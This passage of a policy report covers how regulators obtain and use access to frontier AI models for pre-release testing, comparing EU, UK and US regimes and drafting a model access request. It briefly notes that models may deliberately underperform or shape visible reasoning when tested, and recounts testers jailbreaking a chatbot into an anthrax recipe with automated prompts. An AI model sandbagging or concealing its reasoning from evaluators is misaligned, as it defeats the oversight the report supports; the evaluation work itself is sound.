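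New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois has adopted a comparable framework, according to Ziosi. Supervisors elsewhere can use what developers publish under these laws. California penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so statements covered by that rule deserve somewhat more trust than ordinary company announcements.

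At the federal level, Executive Order 14409 relies on developers' consent. Two bills, the FRONTIER Act and the Great American AI Act, would not give any agency a right to a model unless Congress passed them. The most important question about any federal bill is whether it would override the state laws. If Congress replaced those laws with voluntary testing alone, regulators could have less reliable information than they have now.

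### What financial supervisors can demand under DORA

EU financial supervisors have a separate law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. It makes banks manage the risks from their technology and lets supervisors oversee suppliers they have designated as critical to the financial sector. The first list, from November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Supervisors can demand information from a designated supplier and inspect its premises. If it refuses, they can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months.

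DORA's powers cover the services that a supplier provides to financial firms. If a bank runs an important function on an AI model, its contract must allow the bank and its supervisor to inspect and audit the supplier. A model that no bank has received is not part of any such service, so DORA gives the ECB no right to it. DORA is more useful for testing the banks. The institutions that supervisors select must undergo a realistic simulated attack at least every three years, and a supervisor could press for the attackers to use the most capable model they can lawfully get.

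| Regime | Who may ask | What triggers the right | What they get before release | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, through the AI Office | For information, a need to assess compliance; for the model, insufficient answers or a systemic risk to investigate | Notification; access to the model is disputed | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
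| EU Code of Practice | Evaluators chosen by the developer | The developer's signature | Usually the model, for those evaluators | No direct fine |
| British agreements | AISI | The developer's consent | The model | None in law |
| US federal testing | CAISSI and the security agencies | The developer's consent | The model | None under the executive order |
| California SB 53 | State authorities | A release, an incident or internal use | Risk assessments | Up to $1 million per violation |
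| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | State authorities | Mainly a release or an incident | Documents | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| DORA | EU financial supervisors | The supplier's designation as critical | Nothing, unless banks already use the model | Daily penalties for up to six months |

### Agreement compared with compulsion

Voluntary access has so far been much faster. AISI had tested Mythos Preview and published its results months before the AI Office had any power to compel. A contested demand under the AI Act would require consulting the Board, adopting a decision and waiting for the deadline, and could also lead to a dispute over whether the model is on the market. Christoph compares the AI Act with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which the Commission opened cases against large platforms within months but imposed no fines in the first year. A fine on that timescale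 would come after several newer models had replaced the one the provider refused to give access to.

People are also likely to be more open when they cooperate by choice. An engineer who works with a testing team every week may mention a worrying result that nobody asked about. A formal request goes to the legal department, and Article 91 allows lawyers to answer it. A careful lawyer answers only the question asked. But a company that misleads the AI Office in a formal answer can receive a large fine, while in an informal meeting it mainly risks its reputation, so the formal answer is probably more reliable for a specific fact, such as the date when staff first saw a dangerous capability.

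Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the labs, as Martino Lena mentions. This could give the AI Office the informal knowledge it lacks, but putting teams in US labs would require the developer's consent and probably the US government's.

The main weakness of voluntary access is that the developer can withdraw it at any time, or its government can ask it to, as AISI found in September. A legal right protects against a developer that changes its mind, but offers less protection against the developer's government. If the Commission had been able to order access to Mythos 5 in mid-June, Anthropic would have had to break either EU law or the American export directive, and it would almost certainly have broken EU law.

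A supervisor with legal powers should therefore still seek a written agreement first. The agreement should oblige the developer to give notice before ending access and to let the evaluators finish any tests they have begun. AISI could ask for the same terms but could not impose them. The Commission also prefers to start with talks. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls informal technical dialogues a "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. Talks could continue for months, however, if nobody has decided when they have failed. When Anthropic kept the Commission waiting for Mythos in the spring, the Commission had no power to insist. If that happened again with a model on the EU market, the Commission could use its formal powers, so the wait would be partly its own choice.

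### From an informal meeting to a formal decision

An EU supervisor can raise the pressure in steps, and should set a date for moving to the next step before it starts.

1. **Ask for a meeting.** The aim is to learn which versions of the model exist, who already uses them and when the developer plans to release them. This costs little and needs no legal basis.

2. **Request voluntary access in writing.** The letter should name the version, the purpose, the start date and the number of days, and ask for an answer within perhaps two weeks. A vague request makes it easy for the developer to delay without refusing. A written refusal will also help to justify a formal demand later.

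3. **Open a structured dialogue.** Articles 91 and 92 allow the AI Office to hold one before a formal request but do not require it. It is worthwhile if the developer has a practical objection, such as the security of the evaluator's systems, and a waste of time if the developer simply does not want the test.

4. **Send a formal request for information.** The first questions should be which people and companies in the EU have used any version of the model, including the developer's own staff, and which pre-training run each version comes from. The answers would settle most of the facts in a dispute about the EU market. The AI Office should also ask for the developer's own test results and any reports by outside evaluators.

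5. **Adopt a decision demanding access.** The AI Office consults the Board, and the Commission's decision then explains which ground in Article 92 applies, what access it needs and by when. If the developer has offered part of this voluntarily, the evaluators can start with that part while the dispute over the rest continues.

6. **Require measures or accept commitments.** If the evaluation finds a serious systemic risk, the Commission can demand that the provider reduce it. If the provider offers suitable commitments during a dialogue, the Commission can make them binding, which is usually quicker than arguing over an order.

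7. **Impose a fine.** This is mainly a way to make the next request more effective, since it will come too late for the current model. When serious harm is imminent, the Commission should not wait to reach this step, because it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings.

A cyber agency or a banking supervisor can take only the first two steps on its own. After that, it has to persuade the AI Office to act. It can help most by providing evidence of a risk to the whole EU, for example by showing that several banks share a weakness the model is known to exploit. With that evidence, Article 92 allows the AI Office to ask for the model without first sending a request for information.

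## How much access an evaluation needs

A developer can agree to a regulator's request for access and still provide too little for a useful test. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not say what that means in practice. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a taxonomy to fill this gap. It separates access to the model, information about the model, and time, because plenty of one cannot fully make up for a lack of another. For example, a complete description of the training data is of little use to a team without time to read it.

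### Model access, information and time

With black-box access, evaluators send requests to the model and read its answers. The developer may still give them much more than a customer gets, such as a version that does not refuse or one with the filters switched off. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals and lets evaluators train the model further on their own data. White-box access gives them full access to the internals. They can read and change the activations, which are the intermediate numbers a model computes as it processes text, and can use gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output. The weights can stay on the developer's servers in all three cases.

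The information covers the training data, the set-up of the released product, the developer's own tests, and the safeguards. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues write that teams with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they have to rely on existing tests and cannot repeat the ones that fail for technical reasons.

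The paper combines all this into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. In the table, "sampling" means picking each token from candidates with different probabilities.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Requests and answers; versions from several stages of training; a version without refusal training; visible reasoning; filters on or off | Further training on the evaluator's data; control over sampling; token probabilities; the filters' responses | Full activations and gradients; further training towards any goal the evaluator sets; direct access to the filters |
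| Information | Sensitive topics in the training data, and topics left out; the product's instructions and tools; statements about the developer's own results; how the safeguards work and perform | Settings and data connections of the product; a detailed description of the developer's test methods | A breakdown of the training data; the design of the agent software; full test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds |
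| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suitable for | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk | A significant jump in capability | A step change, when the release decision depends on the result |

Charnock and colleagues match the levels to three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. The Code is ambiguous, and a developer could dispute their reading. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly within reach, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing technical and legal safeguards can probably handle any that remain. AL3 is more experimental, and when they wrote, no outside evaluator had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

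The levels are useful for describing an evaluation but too coarse for a contract. For instance, none of them sets a usage limit. A team that wants to know whether a model can carry out a cyberattack will usually learn more from a large usage allowance than from gradients, so it should ask for each element of access separately.

### How evaluators miss a dangerous capability

Safeguards cause the most obvious false negatives. In September 2026 Anthropic released one set of weights in two forms, Fable 5.1 for the public and Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable's filters fired consistently across all the cyber capability tests, and when they fire, most interfaces pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An outsider who tested Fable's hacking skills through those interfaces would mostly be measuring the older model. With the safeguards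 off, the same weights produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts against known flaws in the Firefox browser, though the test set-up lacked some of the browser's defences.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can still refuse them with the filters off, so evaluators also need a "helpful-only" version without that training. Anthropic's helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range for the company's higher risk tier in a test of automated influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and used simulated people as targets. An evaluator with only the ordinary version might have recorded refusals and never learned that the model could belong in the higher tier.

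Testing the safeguards themselves requires a model with the safeguards on. The testing company Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 in this configuration and did not get a complete exploit from that model alone. This result is useful evidence about the public product, but little evidence of what the underlying model can do. A supervisor that wants to assess both needs access to the model with and without its safeguards.

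**Visible reasoning** is the text a model writes while it works towards an answer. It helps evaluators tell whether a model failed because the task was too hard or because it misread the instructions, declined to help or held back after recognising a test. Without it, they may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. But reasoning that shows no sign of holding back is weaker evidence of full effort than it used to be, because a model may be able to control what it writes there. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 to be among its most capable models at doing this.

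Fine-tuning, or further training, can bring out a capability that refusal training has suppressed. Access to fine-tuning matters most when outsiders will also be able to fine-tune the model, because the developer publishes the weights or sells fine-tuning as a service. If customers can't fine-tune a closed model, a capability that appears only after fine-tuning is a less urgent danger, although anyone who stole the weights could still bring it out. Fine-tuning also gives evaluators some protection against a model that deliberately underperforms.

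**Tool use** matters because evaluators cannot learn from chat alone what a model would do with a terminal, a web browser and the results of its last command. The software around the model also affects its performance. ExploitBench measures progress through 16 stages, from reaching the flawed code to running an attacker's own code. Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 stages in one set of Anthropic's runs and 12.61 in another, in which the software prompted the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early. The gain is modest, but an attacker could add such a message in minutes. Evaluators should have at least the tools that the released product will have, and permission to use their own software.

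**High usage limits** let evaluators run a model until it has finished a task. Britain's AISI normally limits each task in its basic cyber suite to 2.5 million tokens, to compare old and new models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that under this limit OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. When AISI removed the limit, the model also solved the sixth on every attempt. For its larger simulated attacks AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

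**Training details** help evaluators decide what to test. If the data included a lot of material on industrial control systems, a team that had planned to test only office networks would know to add a power plant. They can also prevent overestimates of a model's abilities. The evaluator METR found that Mythos 5.1 did much better than public Claude models on a task that involves speeding up the training of a small language model. METR thought Anthropic might have trained its models specifically for tasks of this kind. With information about the training, it could have determined whether the result reflected a general skill.

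Outside evaluators can use the developer's own results to check whether they are getting too little out of the model. If the developer reports a score of 60% on a type of task and the evaluators get 20%, their set-up probably has a problem, which they should fix before they draw any reassuring conclusions. In an earlier evaluation, OpenAI told METR only that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. This is better than nothing, but the developer alone decides what counts as a contradiction.

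Evaluators need **a near-final version** because later training could make a model more dangerous after they have cleared it. According to Axios' *Scoop*, US officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible.

### The arithmetic of attempts and time

Models do not give the same answer every time, so a single failure is weak evidence that a model can't do a task. If the model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

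Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 2% of attempts. An evaluation of ten attempts has a 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%, chance of producing at least one success, so most evaluations of that size would miss the capability. With a hundred attempts, the chance rises to about 87%. Even a 2% success rate can be dangerous, because an attacker who makes 50 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

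If all *n* attempts fail, evaluators can also work out how high the true success rate could still be. The usual 95% upper bound is the success rate at which *n* failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time. It equals 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

| Attempts | Chance of detecting a 2% success rate | 95% upper bound if every attempt fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 26% |
| 40 | 55% | 7% |
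| 100 | 87% | 3% |
| 149 | 95% | 2% |
| 300 | 99.8% | 1% |

A small test can show that a capability exists but not that it is absent. AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts at "The Last Ones", its simulated attack on a company network, and the model completed it three times. This proves that the model can do it, although its true success rate could be anywhere between about 7% and 65%. If all ten attempts had failed, AISI could not have ruled out a success rate of one in four.

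The formula assumes that the attempts are independent, but in practice they often share a weakness, such as a broken tool that makes every attempt fail. Mythos Preview at first could not complete AISI's second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", which takes place in an industrial system. AISI warned that this did not necessarily show a weakness with industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. Evaluators can then start some attempts past the obstacle, since more attempts from the original starting point would only show more precisely how often the model gets stuck there.

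Usage limits determine how many attempts fit into the available time. Suppose each attempt takes 100 million tokens, as in AISI's large simulations, and the developer allows 200 million tokens a day. The team can make 10 attempts in a working week and 40 in 20 business days, and 100 attempts would take 50 working days. The extra three weeks of access that the Code recommends would raise the chance of detecting a 2% success rate from 18% to only 55%, because the team could still make only two attempts a day.

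Evaluators should therefore calculate how much access they need from the number of attempts the evaluation requires. Two tasks with 100 attempts each, at 100 million tokens per attempt, require 20 billion tokens. If setup takes the first five of the team's 20 days, the team needs about 1.3 billion tokens a day for the remaining 15. At Mythos's current price of $8 per million input tokens, the bill would be at least $160,000 before discounts, so the agreement also has to specify who pays.

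Grey-box access can save some of this effort. If a task has a short answer, evaluators can see a 2% chance of a dangerous answer in the token probabilities, without making hundreds of attempts. Charnock and colleagues suggest that such deeper access could partly make up for a short test. Grey-box access helps much less with a long cyberattack, where success depends on thousands of successive choices and on how the target responds.

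### Why the contract must name the version

AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview under the same name. The first completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts and never completed "Cooling Tower". A newer checkpoint, saved later in the model's training, completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The improvement on "The Last Ones" could be luck, since two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. The evidence of improvement is more convincing when combined with the first ever completion of "Cooling Tower". AISI concluded that later versions of the same model can meaningfully change its estimates. A regulator that relied on AISI's April report would have believed that the model could not complete "Cooling Tower", the industrial attack, when Anthropic already had a version that could.

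The Next Web pointed out that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA is testing. According to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026), the two sides had spent months negotiating how far ENISA could use the model. Their agreement may well be precise, but outsiders can't interpret the results without knowing its terms.

Suppose ENISA reports that Mythos 5 failed to break into a test network. European governments could be somewhat reassured if ENISA tested the helpful-only version with all filters off and a large token allowance. If some filters were still active, they might have caused the failure, and someone who stole the weights could run the model without them. The restriction to defensive use that Techzine reported could even bar ENISA from attacking its own test network, depending on how the contract defines defence.

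An evaluator could not answer these questions from the product's name. Anthropic's system card describes Mythos 5.1 in one place as having more permissive safeguards than Fable 5.1 and in another as having no safeguards. The interface can also affect results. Anthropic explained in June that when Fable 5's filters were triggered, the consumer apps passed the request to an older model and told the user. The programming interface blocked the request by default. Two evaluators testing Fable 5 with the same questions through different interfaces could therefore have recorded different results.

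Model names also affect who keeps access. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reported that some early testers, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, kept Mythos Preview in June after the US export order shut down other versions. A contract that promised "access to Mythos" would have left it unclear whether the older model was enough.

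A contract should specify the exact checkpoint, whether it has had refusal training, which filters are active, and the interface and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model). It should also cover what happens if the model changes. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation that the released version is no longer the one the evaluators tested. One solution is to give evaluators an early checkpoint for building and debugging their tests, then the release candidate for the scored attempts. If the developer changes the weights after that, the evaluators can repeat a small set of tests chosen in advance. The developer should also keep the tested version available for some months so that others can check a surprising result.

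### What evaluators received in 2025 and 2026

Developers and evaluators publish the terms of access unevenly. These are some of the better documented cases.

| Model | Evaluator | Time | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | External evaluators | One week | Before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | AISI; Apollo Research | Less than a week | Before release |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | AISI | Not stated in AISI's reports | Two checkpoints; 10 attempts at "The Last Ones" with up to 100 million tokens each |
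| Claude Mythos 5.1 (2026) | METR | 10 business days | Requests with visible reasoning; 212 benchmark scores; a questionnaire; an interview with an employee |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours of testing | Safeguards on; more than 6,500 requests |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) | 10a Labs | Not stated | Safeguards on; more than 6,700 prompts |
| Claude Mythos 5 (2026) | ENISA | Under way in September | Defensive use only; configuration not disclosed |

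None of the periods in the table reaches 20 business days, so the evaluations of both Sonnet models fell short of AL1 on time alone. METR had about twice as long with Mythos 5.1, and much more information. It used the information as its main evidence and added only three tests of its own, which probably made sense with ten days available. But its conclusions therefore depend heavily on figures from Anthropic. METR called the assessment preliminary and said it was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any particular threshold in its policies.

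METR concluded that Mythos 5.1 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This conclusion was reasonable, because the model fell short of experts on the two tests that required the most judgement, and the employee METR interviewed had the same impression. A supervisor who needed to rule out such automation would want to test the model on many more tasks and repeat some of the 212 benchmarks.

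Developers have been most open about their safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, several versions of their filters, along with design details, known vulnerabilities and the scores the filters assigned. A developer benefits immediately from this work because it can fix the weaknesses testers find. It gains less from learning that its model is more dangerous than it thought, which may be one reason access for capability testing has lagged behind.

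### Developers' objections and the technical answers

The most serious objection to deeper access is the risk that the weights will be stolen. White-box access can help an evaluator, or someone who has broken into the evaluator's systems, reconstruct parts of a model. Developers are not sure they can protect the weights even on their own servers. Anthropic wrote that a highly sophisticated state attacker who made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. A developer facing that risk has good reason not to send a regulator a copy of the weights, and few tests require one.

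| Arrangement | What it protects | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access through an interface with extra functions | The weights, which stay on the developer's servers | The developer runs every function and may see the tests |
| Work on the developer's premises | The weights and confidential documents | Travel, supervision and dependence on the developer's equipment |
| Secure enclave, a sealed computing environment | The weights from the evaluator and the tests from the developer | Hard to use with very large models; everyone must be online at the same time |
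| A copy on the authority's servers | The tests | A second place from which to steal the weights |

Remote access is the best choice for most evaluations. It can provide everything in AL1 and AL2, including further training, which can run on the developer's servers using data the evaluators upload. On-site work is better for reading full test reports or examining activations in bulk. Enclaves would be the fairest solution because they protect both sides, but Charnock and colleagues think they need to become more efficient and less cumbersome before evaluators can rely on them at scale. The US framework reportedly requires high-security storage, which suggests that the government expects to hold some copies itself.

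Developers also worry about trade secrets. Token probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. Other industries manage similar risks with confidentiality agreements, accounts that expire automatically, supervised reading rooms, and rules that give each auditor only the documents their role requires. A developer can also black out details that do not affect a result, such as the name of a pathogen. Evaluators will still remember what they learned, so an authority should expect developers to object to staff who are about to join a competitor.

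Audit logs are harder to agree on. A developer wants a record of what evaluators do with a model version that will help with a cyberattack, since one dishonest employee of the evaluator could misuse it. But the developer would also see the test questions in that record and could train its next model to do well on them. A reasonable compromise is to have a third party store the contents of the requests and open them only if there is evidence of misuse. The developer would still see the volume and timing of the requests, which is enough to notice a stolen account.

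Delay hurts a developer, particularly one whose competitors release a model every few months. Twenty business days is nearly all of the 30-day window the US government asks for, so a foreign evaluator that had to wait for American testers to finish could roughly double the delay. Testing at the same time would add almost no delay. Evaluators can also save time by building their tests on an earlier checkpoint. The developer's staff will still have to answer questions and set up accounts. Charnock and colleagues recommend a single liaison for this work, along with standard terms that need not be renegotiated for every model.

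### A model access request

The request below is for an authority that wants to know whether a new closed model could take over a company's network. Its numbers come from the calculation above and will change with the task. An authority without its own testers could send the same terms through a safety institute, and the European Commission could include them in a decision under Article 92.

If the developer refuses some of the terms, the authority should first give up the ability to train the model further and access to token probabilities. It should insist on the version without safeguards, the token allowance and the exact identity of the model, because a negative result would mean very little without them.

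1. **Purpose.** The authority will test whether the model can carry out a complete attack on a simulated company network, without human help. It needs the results before the developer decides on release.

2. **Version.** The developer provides the release candidate and states its checkpoint identifier, its date and the pre-training run it comes from. Ten business days before testing starts, it provides an earlier checkpoint so that the authority can prepare its tests.

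3. **Configurations.** The developer provides configuration A, without refusal training and with all filters off, and configuration B, with the safeguards planned for release. For every response, it indicates which model produced the answer and whether a filter intervened.

4. **Changes.** The developer does not alter either configuration during the test without the authority's written agreement. If it changes the weights, filters or system prompt before release, it tells the authority within one business day and allows three business days for repeat tests.

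5. **Depth of access.** The authority can see the model's full reasoning, choose the sampling settings, read token probabilities and train configuration A further on its own data. The weights remain on the developer's servers.

6. **Tools and usage.** The authority may use its own agent software and any tool that the released product will offer. The developer allows 1.5 billion tokens per business day and 20 simultaneous sessions, free of charge.

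7. **Permitted use.** The authority may instruct the model to find flaws, write exploits and run them against systems that the authority controls. It does not direct the model at any other system.

8. **Information.** Five business days before testing starts, the developer supplies the system prompt, a list of the product's tools, a summary of cyber-related training data, a description of the safeguards, and its own cyber results with the methods and number of attempts behind them. It points out any result that suggests a higher risk than the others.

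9. **Time.** The authority has 20 business days with the release candidate. The developer adds a day for every day on which a fault on its side prevents testing.

10. **Security.** Only named and vetted staff use the model, through accounts that expire when the test ends. The authority reports a lost credential or a suspected leak within four hours.

11. **Confidentiality of the tests.** The developer does not read the authority's prompts or the model's answers, and does not use them for training. An agreed third party stores them and opens them only if there is evidence of misuse.

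12. **Support.** A named engineer answers technical questions within one business day.

13. **Later checks.** The developer keeps both configurations available to the authority for six months after the test.

14. **Refusals.** If the developer cannot meet a term, it says so within five business days, gives the reason and proposes an alternative. The authority lists every unmet term next to its results.

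## What staff, skills and money an evaluating body needs

An authority needs roughly 25 testers, nearly as many support staff, and about £16 million a year to make good use of the access requested above across all the main risks. The US testing centre has about half that budget. The EU AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people, but they do much else besides testing.

### The jobs in an evaluation

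Machine-learning engineers build the tests and the software that runs them. In May 2026, reporters watched four AISI testers try to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused their direct questions, so they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, and it eventually produced a full recipe, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). A team that could only type questions by hand might well have recorded a refusal and stopped testing.

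Engineers usually can't tell whether a model's biological or chemical recipe would work. A biologist or chemist has to check it, because a fluent answer may leave out the step that beginners get wrong. Cyber specialists judge whether a model's attacks would work. They also build the simulated networks for testing and notice when a model has failed only because the network was broken.

Statisticians work out how many attempts a test needs and what a run of failures rules out, but they are easy to forget when hiring. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes ten kinds of technology specialist, from AI security to forecasting, and none is explicitly a statistician for model tests. Some of those specialists will have statistical training, but a hiring manager should check.

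Security staff vet their colleagues, manage the accounts and protect a model version that will help with an attack. Programme managers make sure the work fits within the access period. A team with 20 days of access loses a quarter of its time if it spends the first week deciding what to ask. In the summer of 2026, the AI Security Institute advertised for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* who can turn "we should probably look into X" into a plan, and who will recommend stopping work that isn't succeeding.

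A regulator with legal powers needs lawyers from the start. If they join only after a test, they may find that the decision demanding access did not cover the evidence the testers collected. In the AI Office, lawyers and technologists work together in case teams that investigate possible breaches, according to the European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026), an advert for a legal officer. Candidates need two or three years' experience in digital, competition or product safety law, including practical work on compliance.

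Finally, somebody has to turn a result into a supervisory decision. If a model completes a simulated attack in six of ten attempts, the authority could demand better safeguards, warn the operators of similar networks, or wait for a larger test. Whoever makes that choice should help design the evaluation, so that the testers measure something that could change the decision.

### Britain and the United States

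The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. The New York Times put its workforce at roughly 100, but that figure probably leaves out non-technical staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that AISI had around 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. A body that only tests models would need fewer supporting staff than AISI, which also advises ministers and funds outside research, but it should not expect most of its staff to be testers.

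Most AISI job offers pay between £65,000 and £145,000. At the top of that range, £74,605 is base salary and £70,395 is a "technical allowance", which lets AISI pay well above normal civil service rates. The employer's pension contribution, nearly 29%, applies only to the base. The New York Times reports that many staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and that some call their time in government a "tour of duty". A public body can recruit good people on those terms, but it should expect many to leave after a few years.

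AISI can hire people of any nationality, although the security clearance for the programme manager's job normally requires five years' residence in Britain. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads one of its red teams, which attack models to find weaknesses.

The US centre, CAISI, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It has also lost staff and has no permanent leader. One director lasted only days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, its parent agency, is now also its acting director. NIST had lost about 420 employees by May 2025.

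The administration asked Congress to raise the centre's budget to $27 million for the 2027 financial year and to pay for 34 new AI posts, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives the total as $28 million, probably because it includes a $0.9 million adjustment that the committee counts separately. The increase comes to about $470,000 per new post, so it presumably has to cover computing and contracts as well as pay. Of the increase, $5 million would go to publishing evaluations and promoting AI that protects "free speech and American values", rather than to work on dangerous capabilities.

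A House bill would authorise $20 million a year for a federal AI security centre. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the centre needed (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). He also proposed removing a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre may hire, then withdrew that proposal too. The cap could matter as much as the budget, because extra money is of limited use if the centre cannot hire more testers.

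### The EU AI Office and ENISA

The published figures for the AI Office seem to conflict because they count different groups of people.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 140 | Planned in May 2024, confirmed in mid-2026 | The whole AI Office |
| More than 40 | Mid-2026 | The AI safety unit |
| 36 | July 2026 | The unit that evaluates models, probably the same safety unit |
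| 71 | July 2026 | The safety unit and the compliance unit together |
| About 40 | During 2027 | New contract posts, mainly in those two units, if the budget allows |
| At least 160 | By 2030 | Pour Demain's target for supervising general-purpose models |

Commissioner Henna Virkkunen gave the AI Office staff figures of 140 and 40 in a parliamentary reply, and said that most of the safety unit have technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* had reported the larger figure as a plan in 2024. The 140 staff are spread across all six of the Office's units, including those for robotics, health and innovation, which do not supervise models.

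*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the figure of 36. A few departures or a different way of counting contract staff could explain the gap between 36 and "over 40". In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) again put the safety unit at about 40.

Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives the two units' combined staff as 71, the best figure to compare with the target of 160 that Christoph cites from the think tank Pour Demain. With 40 more people, the units would have 111, still 49 short. The real gap is larger because the compliance unit also handles parts of the AI Act unrelated to general-purpose models. Comparing the target with the Office's total staff of 140 would wrongly suggest that the Office has nearly met it.

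*EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported a plan for 53 extra staff, and *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (ABC News, 2026) mentioned 38. These figures may overlap with each other and with the 40 posts for 2027, so adding them together could count some posts twice.

The AI Office has stricter hiring rules than AISI. Recruits must be EU citizens, speak two EU languages and pass a general entrance test. Contract staff start on a one-year contract and can normally stay for at most six years. For the technical and legal grades, the first nine months are probation. Salaries advertised in 2025 ranged from about $55,000 to $120,000 and were taxed at a low rate. Transformer reported that hiring took months, that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited, and that at least two people had left the Office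 for AISI that year.

The six-year limit is a particular problem for testing. Even if everyone stayed for the full term, a team of 25 would lose about four people a year, along with their knowledge of why earlier tests had failed. The Commission could avoid this by giving permanent posts to the people who maintain its tests.

In the spring, AI Office officials reportedly thought the Office had too few staff, and too little authority within the Commission, to respond to a major crisis (LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). ENISA supports the Commission on cybersecurity, but Virkkunen's reply did not include the number of ENISA staff who do this. ENISA's total headcount would be a poor measure of its capacity to evaluate AI models, since most of an agency's cybersecurity staff may never have tested one.

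### An estimate of the team

The number of testers an evaluating body needs depends on how many models it receives and how long each takes to test. The inputs below are assumptions, and an authority should replace them with its own figures.

- Developers release 18 models a year that deserve a full evaluation.
- The authority tests each model in four risk areas, such as cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of human control.
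- Three people work for three weeks on each risk area.
- A tester has 40 working weeks a year for evaluations, after holidays, training and illness.

The year's work is 18 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 648 person-weeks, or about 16 full-time testers. But releases don't arrive evenly. If three models arrive in one 30-day window, they need 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 108 person-weeks of testing. Finishing that in just under 4.3 weeks takes about 25 people. Sixteen people could finish only about two of the three models, so the authority has to hire enough testers for its busiest periods.

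| Assumptions | Testers needed on average | Testers needed at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 16 | 25 |
| 12 models a year instead of 18 | 11 | 25 |
| Four weeks per risk area instead of three | 22 | 34 |
| All three models available for the same three weeks only | 16 | 36 |

Testing fewer models saves nothing if they still arrive at the same time. Longer tests are expensive, although four weeks is no more than the 20 business days in the Code of Practice.

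A team of 25 would have 352 spare person-weeks a year, which it needs for building harder tests as models improve. The testers are not interchangeable. With four risk areas, the team would have only about six people in each, and a biologist cannot take over a cyberattack simulation if two cybersecurity colleagues resign. The authority can reduce the peak workload by testing a minor update only in the areas where the model is likely to have changed.

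The supporting staff might consist of six engineers for the test software and servers, four security staff, four people who prepare supervisory decisions, three lawyers, two statisticians, two programme managers and two senior managers. These 23 people would bring the total to 48. The AI Office's two units could in principle cover these jobs, but their staff also read developers' documents, write guidance and run investigations.

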